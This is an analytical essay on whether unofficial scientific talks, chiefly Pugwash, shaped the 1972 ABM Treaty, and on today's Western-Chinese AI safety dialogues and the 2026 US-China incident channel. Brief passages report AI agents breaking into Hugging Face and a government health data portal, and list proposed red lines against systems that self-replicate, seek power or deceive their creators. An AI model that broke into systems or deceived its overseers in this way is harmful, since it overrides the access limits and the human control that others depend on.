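The growth of the Soviet missile force explains the timing better than any other rival explanation. As long as the Soviet Union was behind, agreeing that neither side should upset the balance meant agreeing to stay behind. Once it had more missiles, the American argument could become more acceptable to Soviet leaders even if they had learned nothing new about missile defense.

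Adler says the Soviet motives included locking in parity with the United States, strengthening détente (the easing of relations with the West), and projecting Soviet power. Evangelista credits the scientists, but agrees that the desire for some success in arms control strongly motivated Brezhnev and Kosygin.

However, Soviet leaders who wanted recognition as equals could have got it from a treaty on offensive missiles, which Moscow had insisted on including since 1966. Instead, in the winter of 1970–71 they pressed to settle missile defense first. Martin similarly argues that if they had still believed in missile defense and expected better systems soon, they would hardly have given up the chance to deploy them just for the sake of détente.

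Soviet military doctrine also changed during the 1960s. According to the historian David Holloway, Soviet planners moved away from striking first when an American attack looked imminent and toward making sure that they could retaliate. This removed an obstacle to accepting the argument that missile defense encourages first strikes, because generals who intended to strike first in a crisis would not have worried about that.

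Scholars disagree about when Soviet doctrine changed. Adler notes that Michael MccGwire, a specialist on Soviet military policy, placed the change at the end of 1966, while Christoph Bluth thought it began in 1964 and 1965. Adler sides with Bluth, citing a flurry of Soviet articles from those years that discussed a possible change of doctrine. Bluth's dates overlap with the scientists' most intensive meetings, but this is weak evidence that the meetings had an effect. Martin notes that a shift this broad has several possible explanations. The new doctrine did not by itself change policy on missile defense, since Kosygin was still defending interceptors in February 1967.

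### An American system to stop

Until September 1967 the United States had not decided to deploy a missile defense, so a ban would have required only the Soviet Union to stop building. McNamara's announcement of Sentinel changed this. Three months later Millionshchikov put the reduction of missile defenses on the agenda in Moscow, and in July 1968 the Soviet government announced it would negotiate.

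Adler lists the American lead in technology and the arrival of MIRV among the Soviet motives. Nixon also intended to use the American ABM system in bargaining. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that his administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together in the ABM Treaty negotiations, and that each is a defensible way to reduce the chances of war. The best evidence that the pressure worked is the freeze on offensive missiles that Moscow accepted in May 1971.

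The main problem with this explanation is that it fits poorly with the claim that Soviet engineers had given up on interceptors. If they thought missile defense was hopeless, it is unclear why they would make concessions to stop an American system. They may have expected American electronics to succeed where theirs had failed, or feared that a small system would grow.

Fear of Safeguard was a form of the stability argument, because it assumed that one country's defense threatens the other's ability to retaliate. But a Soviet general could believe this about American interceptors without being persuaded by an American physicist, and still think Soviet interceptors were harmless. Soviet officials needed persuading of the less obvious claim that their country's own defenses made it less safe by provoking the United States to add warheads.

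The diplomatic record from the winter of 1969–70 contains little evidence that Soviet officials had accepted that claim. Semenov may have been criticizing American missile defense alone, the only kind that Soviet publicity attacked. By 1971 Shchukin was proposing to ban territorial defenses on both sides, which fits the scientists' argument better but also fits a bargain in which each side gave up the same thing.

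### Adler's American experts

American officials repeatedly put the stability argument to Soviet leaders in 1967, and Semenov later praised McNamara for it. Adler's account of where these officials got the argument gives scientists a large part, but places their success in Washington rather than Moscow.

His central concept is the epistemic community, a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Members can come from different professions. The community he describes was American and included economists and political scientists as well as physicists.

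In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at the RAND Corporation, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles on their bases. The vulnerability of retaliatory forces became an obsession at RAND. In 1957 Wiesner directed the staff of the Gaither study, a government review of defense, and Adler quotes him as concluding then that the United States could not protect its people in a global nuclear war.

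If a population cannot be protected, its safety depends on the other side having no reason to attack. Around 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling and others developed this idea into a theory of arms control. In this theory, two adversaries who both wanted to avoid war could keep their weapons but cooperate to make their forces less tempting to attack and less likely to be used by mistake. The fall 1960 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, was devoted to arms control. An enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out, which was unprecedented for such specialized work.

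The community's several factions disagreed, but Adler argues that they held together because they shared common ground against rivals. Some rivals thought nuclear wars could be won, while others wanted complete disarmament. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg as saying that most senior officers found the theory odd because it seemed to imply that the United States should not defend its own cities.

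Members then carried the theory into government. Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and York all sat on the first President's Science Advisory Committee. Adler credits the experts with designing a coherent agenda for negotiation, thinking through American bargaining positions, researching ways to verify an agreement, and suggesting the conditions under which a party could withdraw. He also says they helped to transmit arms control ideas to the Soviet Union.

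Adler calls this process evolutionary. A government selects an idea from several competing ones, institutions retain it, and it spreads to other countries. In his account, the American government's choice of these ideas as the basis for negotiation became "the seed of the ABM regime". He presents this as a challenge to structural realism, the theory that the distribution of power among states drives their behavior. A structural realist could explain the treaty by Soviet parity alone. Adler would answer that parity made some agreement possible but does not explain why it was an agreement against defending one's own cities.

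Kubbig and von Hippel argue that the decisive persuasion took place between American and Soviet scientists, and that the Soviet scientists then pressed the case with their own government. Adler argues that it took place between American experts and American officials, and that the Soviet government encountered the idea as the American negotiating position. If Pugwash and Doty's group had never discussed missile defense, but Wiesner, York and the others had still persuaded McNamara, a treaty much like the one of 1972 would still have been likely on Adler's account but doubtful on Kubbig's.

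The two accounts overlap. Adler's notes cite the paper that Ruina and Gell-Mann gave at Udaipur, along with von Hippel's claim about Artsimovich and Millionshchikov. The accounts also involve many of the same people. Wiesner, for example, argued against missile defense in the White House in January 1967 and in Moscow that December. Even if the official channel mattered more, the American scientists would deserve much of the credit for the arguments made through it.

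The American half of this account is well documented. By 1966 McNamara was repeating the experts' reasoning to Johnson, and he later presented it to Kosygin and Dobrynin. The Soviet half is weaker because Adler wrote before Evangelista published his findings from the Soviet archives, and his notes on the Soviet side rely heavily on one American book, Samuel Payne's *The Soviet Union and SALT* (1980). The account is also weakened by Washington's inconsistent advocacy. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep some missile defense, and the idea of tight limits survived partly because Congress would not pay for a larger system.

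Soviet scientists heard the argument against missile defenses in 1964 and Kosygin heard it in 1967, yet Moscow did not accept tight limits until 1970. By then the argument was much the same, but the balance of missiles and the American missile defense program had changed. This suggests that hearing the argument, from either source, did not change Soviet policy by itself but gave Soviet leaders a reason they could use once they had other motives for an agreement.

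### Martin's six claims

Martin broke the case for unofficial diplomacy into six claims and graded the evidence from Pugwash for each.

| Claim about unofficial talks | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They produce new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans had developed the argument before they brought it to Pugwash |
| They change participants' policy preferences | Strong | The shift in Millionshchikov's views during 1964 |
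| Those changes would not have happened otherwise | Weak | Some Soviet citizens came to oppose missile defense by reading and reflection |
| Participants change their governments' policies | Weak | Soviet scientists had access, but there is little record of their using it |
| They build confidence that the other side will keep an agreement | None for sharing information, strong for building relationships | Scientists came to trust one another, but officials probably did not trust one another more as a result |
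| They lead to better policy that both sides can accept | Weak | The treaty improved relations but had little direct effect on the arms race |

The "strong" grade for changed preferences is generous, because it depends mainly on two Americans who thought they had seen the head of the Soviet delegation change his mind. Martin reasons that if he did, others probably did too, since so little evidence survives about any of them. That is plausible, but it is an inference from a single case.

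The "weak" grade for changing governments matters most for policy. It fits Martin's even odds on whether the scientists' warnings were crucial but, as one reader of her study objected, is hard to reconcile with her conclusion that the case is a proof of concept for "very large effects". Elsewhere Martin writes that the leaders were already strongly inclined to favor limits and that the scientists gave them an additional reason. The reader thought this suggested that Pugwash had raised the odds of a decision that was already more likely than not, and asked her to state probabilities instead of using phrases such as "a good case".

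Martin does not appear to have answered this objection. When a different reader asked whether she picked the case because it was a success, she replied that she wanted to learn how good the best outcomes of unofficial talks can be, not what a typical dialogue achieves. This is a fair answer about selection, because it makes sense to study the apparent successes if a few big ones account for most of the value of such talks. But it does not answer the objection about confidence, because a case can show how good the best outcomes are only if the success was real.

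The chance that the scientists made the difference is probably below 50 percent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Soviet leaders would have accepted limits only if someone convinced them that missile defense was dangerous. Even then, American officials might have been enough to convince them. If there was also a 50 percent chance that the Soviet leaders needed to hear it from their own scientists, the chance that the scientists made the difference is 25 percent. The second figure is only an illustration, but any figure below 100 percent brings the total below 50 percent.

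In her reply about selection, Martin also said that she had not spent much time on the details of SALT. Those details weaken her claim that Moscow probably needed the discussions to propose extensive limits, because it was the Americans who proposed defending only the capitals. The scientists may still have prepared Moscow to accept that proposal.

She also does not think that the treaty did much to slow the arms race. Soviet warheads multiplied anyway, neither country planned a defense against a full-scale attack, and she doubts that the treaty prevented a destabilizing system even in the longer term. She thinks its value was mostly diplomatic. Both governments now said that missile defense could be destabilizing and that their forces should be roughly equal, which made each less uncertain about the other's intentions even if one of them was pretending. If she is right, "very large effects"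 refers more to the importance of the subject than to any change in the danger of war.

### Rubinson's review

The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the literature on Pugwash in 2019 for the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization. Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, wanted to know whether Pugwash was an example of successful giving. In the foundation's published response, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, Karnofsky (2019) thought that Rubinson had made a "fairly strong case" that the conferences influenced international politics. Historians associate the conferences especially with the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty, and people closely involved in both negotiations credited Pugwash directly.

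A literature review adds less evidence than it seems to, because it collects historians' conclusions, and many of their conclusions about the ABM Treaty depend on the same few participants. Karnofsky noted that he had not read a detailed case for impact and was taking the findings at face value. Rubinson's review also suggests that Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy may have peaked in the 1980s, so the treaty may not be the best example of that influence, even for someone who thinks the conferences mattered.

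Rubinson points out that Pugwash has no institutional archive, and that historians have paid less attention to its funding and to the effects of communism and anticommunism on the conferences. According to figures Karnofsky takes from the review, the American Pugwash group took in $21,000 in 1964 and spent nearly all of it. Such a small budget makes even a 25 percent chance of having brought about the treaty look like a good return, if the treaty was worth having.

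Specialists disagree about how much Pugwash achieved. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on the organization, refer to its "modest impact on world politics" and find it notable that its reputation is still considerable. Kraft and colleagues cite a distinction between a group's direct and indirect influence on state policy. Many scholars who credit Pugwash with indirect influence, such as spreading ideas and training experts, could reasonably doubt that it caused a particular Soviet decision.

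### The conservative objection

American conservatives, by contrast, thought Pugwash had influenced their own government rather than the Soviet one. When Reagan took office in 1981, some warned him against a new round of strategic arms talks and blamed Pugwash for the previous two rounds. In their account, Wiesner and others went to the Moscow conference of 1960, joined the Kennedy administration within weeks, and designed a policy under which the United States gave up its nuclear superiority while the Soviet Union kept building.

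This account is partly right. Wiesner went to Moscow and became Kennedy's science adviser, and the Soviet missile force grew much faster than the American one after the mid-1960s. The argument about open and closed societies is also serious. An American scientist who returned from a conference opposed to missile defense could testify to Congress and help hold a program to a tied vote, while a Soviet scientist could do nothing similar. If both came home equally convinced, only the American program would suffer, and the Soviet leadership could gain from the talks without changing its mind.

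If the Soviet leaders feared American technology and saw American scientists campaigning against it, they could have signed the treaty to stop that technology without changing their own views on missile defence. This explanation is reasonable because the Party had sent its delegates to the early Pugwash conferences to promote Soviet policy.

The charge of unilateral disarmament is wrong. The United States was developing MIRV, and the 1972 agreements left it free to continue. The treaty placed the same limits on both countries' defenses, and Nixon gave up little because Congress was unlikely to fund a wider defense. American scientists had developed their argument at home, by studying their own country's vulnerability. Adler traces the argument to RAND and government committees, where Soviet delegates were unlikely to have planted it.

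The conservatives had a stronger case in doubting that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence. This dispute continued long after the treaty. Adler cites a 1979 article in which Garthoff replied to Donald Brennan, Doty's predecessor as chairman. Garthoff had helped to negotiate the treaty, and Brennan was among the best-informed critics of the thinking behind it. Both knew the published Soviet writings well, which suggests that reading more of them would not have settled the matter.

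### What Soviet records could settle

The decisive period is from early 1967 to April 1970. If technical failure caused the change, there should be a report from the weapons builders or the armed forces advising a cutback before the American offer arrived. If scientists caused it, there should be a memorandum or a note of a conversation in which Millionshchikov, Keldysh or Artsimovich recommended limits, and some sign that leaders took up the recommendation. If American officials caused it, the Politburo's papers should cite Dobrynin's reports or Johnson's letter when explaining why missile defenses were dangerous.

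The instructions to the Soviet delegation at SALT would be especially useful. They could show when Moscow first authorized tight limits, and whether it told the delegates to call missile defense destabilizing because the leaders believed this or because the argument would appeal to the Americans.

| Soviet records | What they could show | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo discussions of missile defense, 1967–70 | The reasons leaders gave one another | Apparently not yet available to historians of Pugwash |
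| Instructions to the SALT delegation | When and why Moscow accepted tight limits | Apparently not yet available |
| Reports from the General Staff and the Military-Industrial Commission | How the interceptors performed, and what Gryzlov and Shchukin made of the December 1967 talks | Apparently not yet available |
| Files of the Central Committee, Foreign Ministry and Academy of Sciences | Who approved the scientists' travel, and some of what they reported | Evangelista gained access in Moscow |
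| Records of the Soviet Pugwash Committee | How the Party directed the early delegations | Lüscher used them |
| Millionshchikov's papers | What he wrote for his superiors | Evangelista found the 1972 draft memorandum there |

The available files come largely from the bodies that approved and organized the scientists' trips. Files from the people who tested the interceptors and decided what to give up seem to be missing. Historians therefore find much about the scientists and little about the advice of engineers and generals, and can easily overrate the scientists' influence.

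## Since 2023: talks between Western and Chinese AI researchers

In October 2023, Western and Chinese AI researchers began regular unofficial talks about the dangers of advanced AI. Their governments held a first official meeting on AI in May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Unlike Doty's group, the best-known unofficial group publishes its conclusions, so its requests are public. It is much harder to show that either government acted on them.

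### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum, a small nonprofit, organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article whose writers liken the series to Pugwash. The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, an English country house near Oxford. (Noema puts it at Bletchley, where the British government held its own AI summit two weeks later.)

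*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, lists nineteen signatories of the Ditchley statement, most of whom worked outside China. They included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Yao is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Zeng Yi, who also served on a United Nations advisory body on AI, signed too. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, joined for the second meeting. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants, records Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Hinton of the second and third.

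| Meeting | Date | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | October 18–20, 2023 | Register the most capable models; spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing | March 10–11, 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai | July 22–25, 2025 | Keep advanced systems aligned with human intentions and under human control |

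The Beijing statement is the most specific. It proposed banning the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, along with systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. IT-Online, a South African trade publication, reports that the Venice meeting then focused on how to enforce these red lines. The participants thought highly capable systems would probably arrive within decades but might be imminent, so they wanted governments to start preparing for an emergency immediately.

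Under the Venice plan, each country's AI safety authority would meet with its counterparts abroad and agree on how to report and respond to incidents. Developers would have to show their country's authority that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries could then enforce the common standard by denying market access to anyone who did not comply.

The penalty works only if a country can find out whether a foreign system has crossed a line. American and Chinese regulators would need to know, for example, whether the other country's models could copy themselves onto other computers. Companies have strong commercial and security reasons not to let a rival government examine their best systems. The participants evidently saw the problem, since IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for independent research on verifying safety claims. The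 policy database AGORA marks this statement as "enacted" by a multinational initiative, but that initiative is IDAIS itself, and the statement does not bind any government.

The Shanghai meeting ended the day before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes that conference as China's flagship AI event and a hub for policy dialogues, with an opening speech by the premier, Li Qiang. The timing was convenient for foreign visitors and gave them a better chance of meeting Chinese officials than a separate trip would have.

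The dialogues have become less frequent. IDAIS met three times in its first eleven months, but its next meeting, in Shanghai, came ten months later. In March 2026, IDAIS's account of the series, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, listed no meeting after Shanghai.

Agreement among attendees is weak evidence that the meetings changed any minds. In May 2023, five months before Ditchley, Bengio, Hinton, Zhang and Zeng had all signed a one-sentence public warning that AI might cause human extinction. Organizers tend to invite people who already take the danger seriously, and those who disagree with a statement can decline to sign it. But the meetings did move the group from a general warning to a list of specific things that AI systems should not be able to do. A Chinese scientist who signs that list alongside Americans also takes a position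 that his colleagues and his government can read.

### Companies, policy institutes and conferences

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started an older series of talks in 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it at first. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation were partners. This group draws on former officials and security specialists and concentrates on military uses of AI, whereas IDAIS gathers computer scientists to discuss loss of control.

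One of its products is an agreed glossary of AI terms. Without agreed definitions, two governments could sign the same sentence and disagree about what it required, because a phrase such as "human control" can mean that a person approves each action or only that a person could step in.

The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, also helped to host the Venice meeting of IDAIS. The flattering comparison with Pugwash in Noema is therefore better read as a statement of ambition than as an independent assessment.

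In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported another series of talks, held in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organization, had brought staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, three North American AI companies, to meet Chinese experts from Tsinghua and other institutions. According to the newspaper, the White House and officials in Britain and China knew about the talks. Unlike professors, company staff can change how their own employer tests its models without waiting for a government. But they also have more to keep confidential, which may be one reason the meetings produced no public statement.

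Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, runs more open events. On July 5, 2024, it hosted a forum at the World AI Conference with sessions on safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. Bengio, Zhang and Zeng attended, as did Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab, and Gao Wen, the head of the Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen. Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. Foreigners at such a forum can talk to people who advise the Chinese leadership, though Gao had his access years before the forum and did not need foreign colleagues to get it.

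Singapore has offered a third location for these talks, inviting researchers and policymakers to a 2025 conference that produced SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, including some from American and Chinese institutions. They agreed on which research would be valuable and did not have to accept limits on what anyone could build. This made agreement easier than at IDAIS but gave governments less to act on.

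To find suitable subjects for talks, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents in the original languages. Their paper, *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, reports common ground on the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of systems and the need to consult many kinds of people. These are milder subjects than the Beijing red lines. The documents show only what governments and companies are willing to write down, and the two countries may use the word "transparency" for quite different policies. Still, the comparison gives organizers a reason to start with reliability if they want an early result.

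### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI risks, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not meet again in this format before Biden left office. On November 16, 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

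In September 2026 the subject came up again, this time in trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, co-chaired it.

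Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and gives the date as "in November 2026". Both texts mention a channel for incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the same terms in *Urgent* (2026), as did Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

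Bessent suggested that the dialogue cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, welcomed the talks but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

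The United States has shown less interest in that channel. It took part in the 2026 United Nations dialogue on AI only at working level, and its representative emphasized adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In the written submissions to that dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Scientists who want governments to act on safety therefore cannot assume that governments share their priority.

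### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, and it addresses a kind of incident that has already occurred. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, considers this kind of unauthorized access likely to trigger a notification.

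Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers. A message from Washington calling it an accident could prevent retaliation, but Washington would send the same message if the attack were deliberate. Beijing would have more reason to believe the message if it arrived before Chinese officials had noticed anything, or if it included technical details they could check against their own records.

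Both conditions require the American government to know what happened, which it usually would not unless the company told it. Triolo therefore thinks each country first needs rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on how serious an incident has to be to count. He also thinks the channel would need its own technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says both countries' leaders should quickly hear about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

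Officials had not settled these details by mid-November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Chan said there that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official and now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar point at a panel there. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

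### Did the November exchange take place?

On November 10, 2026, Bessent said that the two presidents would advance the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that there had been conversations at a technical level, "but we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips.

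Trump and Xi met on November 19. Bessent said on television afterward that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

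The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not connect this with military operations. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the meeting included the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would first have to define a major military operation and decide how much a person must do to count as involved.

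The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is more likely to hold than the Shenzhen agreement, although the Shenzhen agreement would cover far more. A military can keep a person in charge of nuclear launches without losing much, because launches are rare and the decision already belongs to a head of state. In an ordinary battle, requiring a person to approve each step may slow a force down, and the force that drops the requirement first could gain an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

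The presidents' meeting was separate from the exchange that the governments had promised in September. UDN reported that officials had set the exchange for November 27 and were still working out the agenda and participants. There is no confirmed report that it took place or of anything it decided. The sources disagree about whether it was to be the first. Yeni Şafak, citing the American administration, called the November talks inaugural, but the Chinese commerce ministry had already announced a first dialogue in September. The ministry's version fits the joint announcement better, since both texts refer to the "next" exchange.

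### Claims that the unofficial talks had an effect

The incident channel looks like the best candidate for an unofficial idea that became policy. In September 2024 the Venice meeting proposed that national authorities agree on reporting incidents and preparing for emergencies, and two years later the American and Chinese governments set out to create a channel for reporting incidents. But the only evidence of a connection is that the proposal came first and resembles the policy. The two governments may simply have followed the example of hotlines, which governments have used since the Cold War, or responded to newspaper reports in the summer of 2026 about AI agents breaking into other people's computers.

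The official dialogue also differs in its details from the Venice plan, which relied on national AI safety authorities. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier have led the dialogue as part of trade talks. The sentences announcing it mention no scientists or unofficial meetings, but governments seldom give credit in such texts, so the omission shows little by itself. Rubio's remark suggests that technical staff have taken part at a lower level. If any of them had attended IDAIS or helped write a Venice proposal into an official paper, that would be evidence of influence.

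Xi presented the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, the day the first IDAIS meeting opened at Ditchley. It already included the principle that AI should always remain under human control, so the scientists cannot have supplied the phrase "human control" at that meeting. Xi repeated the call in Shenzhen, sixteen months after an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai on the same theme. The scientists may still have influenced what Chinese officials take the phrase to mean.

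The timing better supports a role for the Brookings–Tsinghua group, which had spent five years discussing AI and national security when Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. The group could have helped Chinese specialists understand what Washington wanted and why. It cannot have been necessary for the American half of the statement, because the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the United States to keep a person in the loop. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. It is unclear why Beijing agreed that November after not doing so in May. Possible reasons include official pressure, the wish for a result at Biden's last summit with Xi, and advice from people who had discussed the matter with Americans for years. Neither government credited unofficial talks when announcing the statement.

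Some observers have also claimed that Xi listens to scientists who worry about AI. In August 2024 *The Economist* asked whether Xi shared their fears, and mentioned a letter that he had sent to Yao that June. In July the Party's Central Committee had called for a system to supervise AI safety. The letter shows that Xi values Yao, who had by then signed the statements from Ditchley and Beijing. But the published text was about Yao's teaching, his research and his role in training Chinese scientists, and did not endorse his views on AI risk. Yao could also have worried about AI, and written to Xi, without attending an international dialogue.

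Some participants in the unofficial talks have also advised or briefed officials, which is easier to establish than any effect of the talks on policy. Bengio chairs an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Zeng advised the United Nations, and Gao has spoken to the Politburo. These men can therefore quickly pass on to officials what they learn at unofficial meetings.

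The official steps so far also leave out IDAIS's most demanding requests. Neither the September texts nor the accounts from Shenzhen include compulsory registration of powerful models, penalties for crossing a red line or independent checks on safety claims. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He told the Shenzhen summit that his government opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

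## How far the Pugwash case supports AI dialogues

Writers who want Western and Chinese AI researchers to keep talking often cite Pugwash, and many treat its effect on arms control as settled. A commentary in Fortune (2024) credits the first conference with laying the foundations for treaties that "saved our world from risks of annihilation". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls the conferences a famous example of scientists reducing the role of nuclear arms in politics, and cites the Nobel Prize organization. Pugwash's 1995 Nobel Peace Prize is good evidence of its reputation but weak evidence that any treaty depended on it.

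### The comparison and its critics

*AI's Pugwash Moment* (2023), by Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé, called for a new Pugwash movement on AI. Slaughter had run policy planning at the State Department, and Chehadé had headed ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. Governments and companies had already published scores of principles for AI, so they expected the new movement to work differently from the old one, mainly by connecting people and getting sensible measures widely adopted. The Americans had a narrower task in 1964, which was to persuade the Soviets of one argument.

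The signatories of the 2024 Beijing statement on AI red lines cited the Cold War as a precedent, writing that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert a thermonuclear catastrophe, according to Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks*. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby instead draws his comparison from the official negotiations. He thinks American controls on chip exports have failed and that Washington and Beijing should strike a safety agreement, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons, The Wire China reports.

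Scientists can test one another's warnings about AI, which is a better argument for the comparison than the treaties Pugwash claims credit for. The case against missile defense rested partly on a forecast of how governments would behave, which physicists had no special authority to make. A researcher who warns that an AI system may escape its developers' control is making a claim about the system, which a Chinese colleague can test on a Chinese model. If the claim is true, the system endangers the developer's own country too, whatever its rival does. Scientists should therefore find it easier to persuade one another about AI than about missile defense. Persuading governments to slow down is harder, because one that does so alone may fall behind, and AI researchers are no better than the physicists were at predicting whether a rival would do the same.

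In 1996, long before anyone organized AI dialogues, Kubbig advised Pugwash to begin quiet, long-term talks with several countries whose nuclear policies worried him, including China. He called the parallels with American-Soviet relations at the start of the 1960s "striking" and hoped such talks could help avoid a new cold war. He attributed Pugwash's earlier success to raising an important subject at the right moment, building lasting networks, and looking for common interests. He warned that differences in values and foreign policy would make common political interests with China hard to find, and proposed starting with subjects such as converting military industry to civilian use.

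His parallel is a reason to hold talks with China, but it does not show that they would succeed, because two governments with little common ground may need an unofficial channel and still get nothing from it. He also drew his conditions from a success that he rated more highly than the evidence supports. Pugwash has followed part of his advice. Its *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* (2025) reports that its secretary general met the president of the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, who is also a vice chairman of the standing committee of China's legislature. Pugwash's website also reports a Pugwash meeting in Beijing on nuclear risks and disruptive technologies.

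Pugwash itself has raised doubts about the comparison. On July 13, 2026, it brought twenty specialists from computing, physics, law, geopolitics and industry to Rome. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that arms control offers useful lessons, but that its models cannot be transferred directly to AI, a general-purpose technology developed largely by private companies. A single treaty or institution is therefore unlikely to be enough. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes continued talks and voluntary norms, but urges American negotiators to avoid at all costs binding commitments and verifiable metrics of the kind that made up the ABM Treaty.

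These objections are strong reasons not to expect AI dialogues to produce another agreement like the ABM Treaty. The scientists' argument about missile defense could lead to a treaty that set a number of interceptors and listed the permitted radars. If AI offers nothing similar to count, a Chinese scientist who is fully convinced by his Western colleagues can warn his government but cannot give it a proposal it could safely sign.

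### Seven conditions, then and now

The table lists seven conditions that helped the scientists or the treaty in the 1960s.

| Condition | In the 1960s | For AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could reach leaders | Yes, on both sides | Yes for several Chinese participants, less clearly for Western ones |
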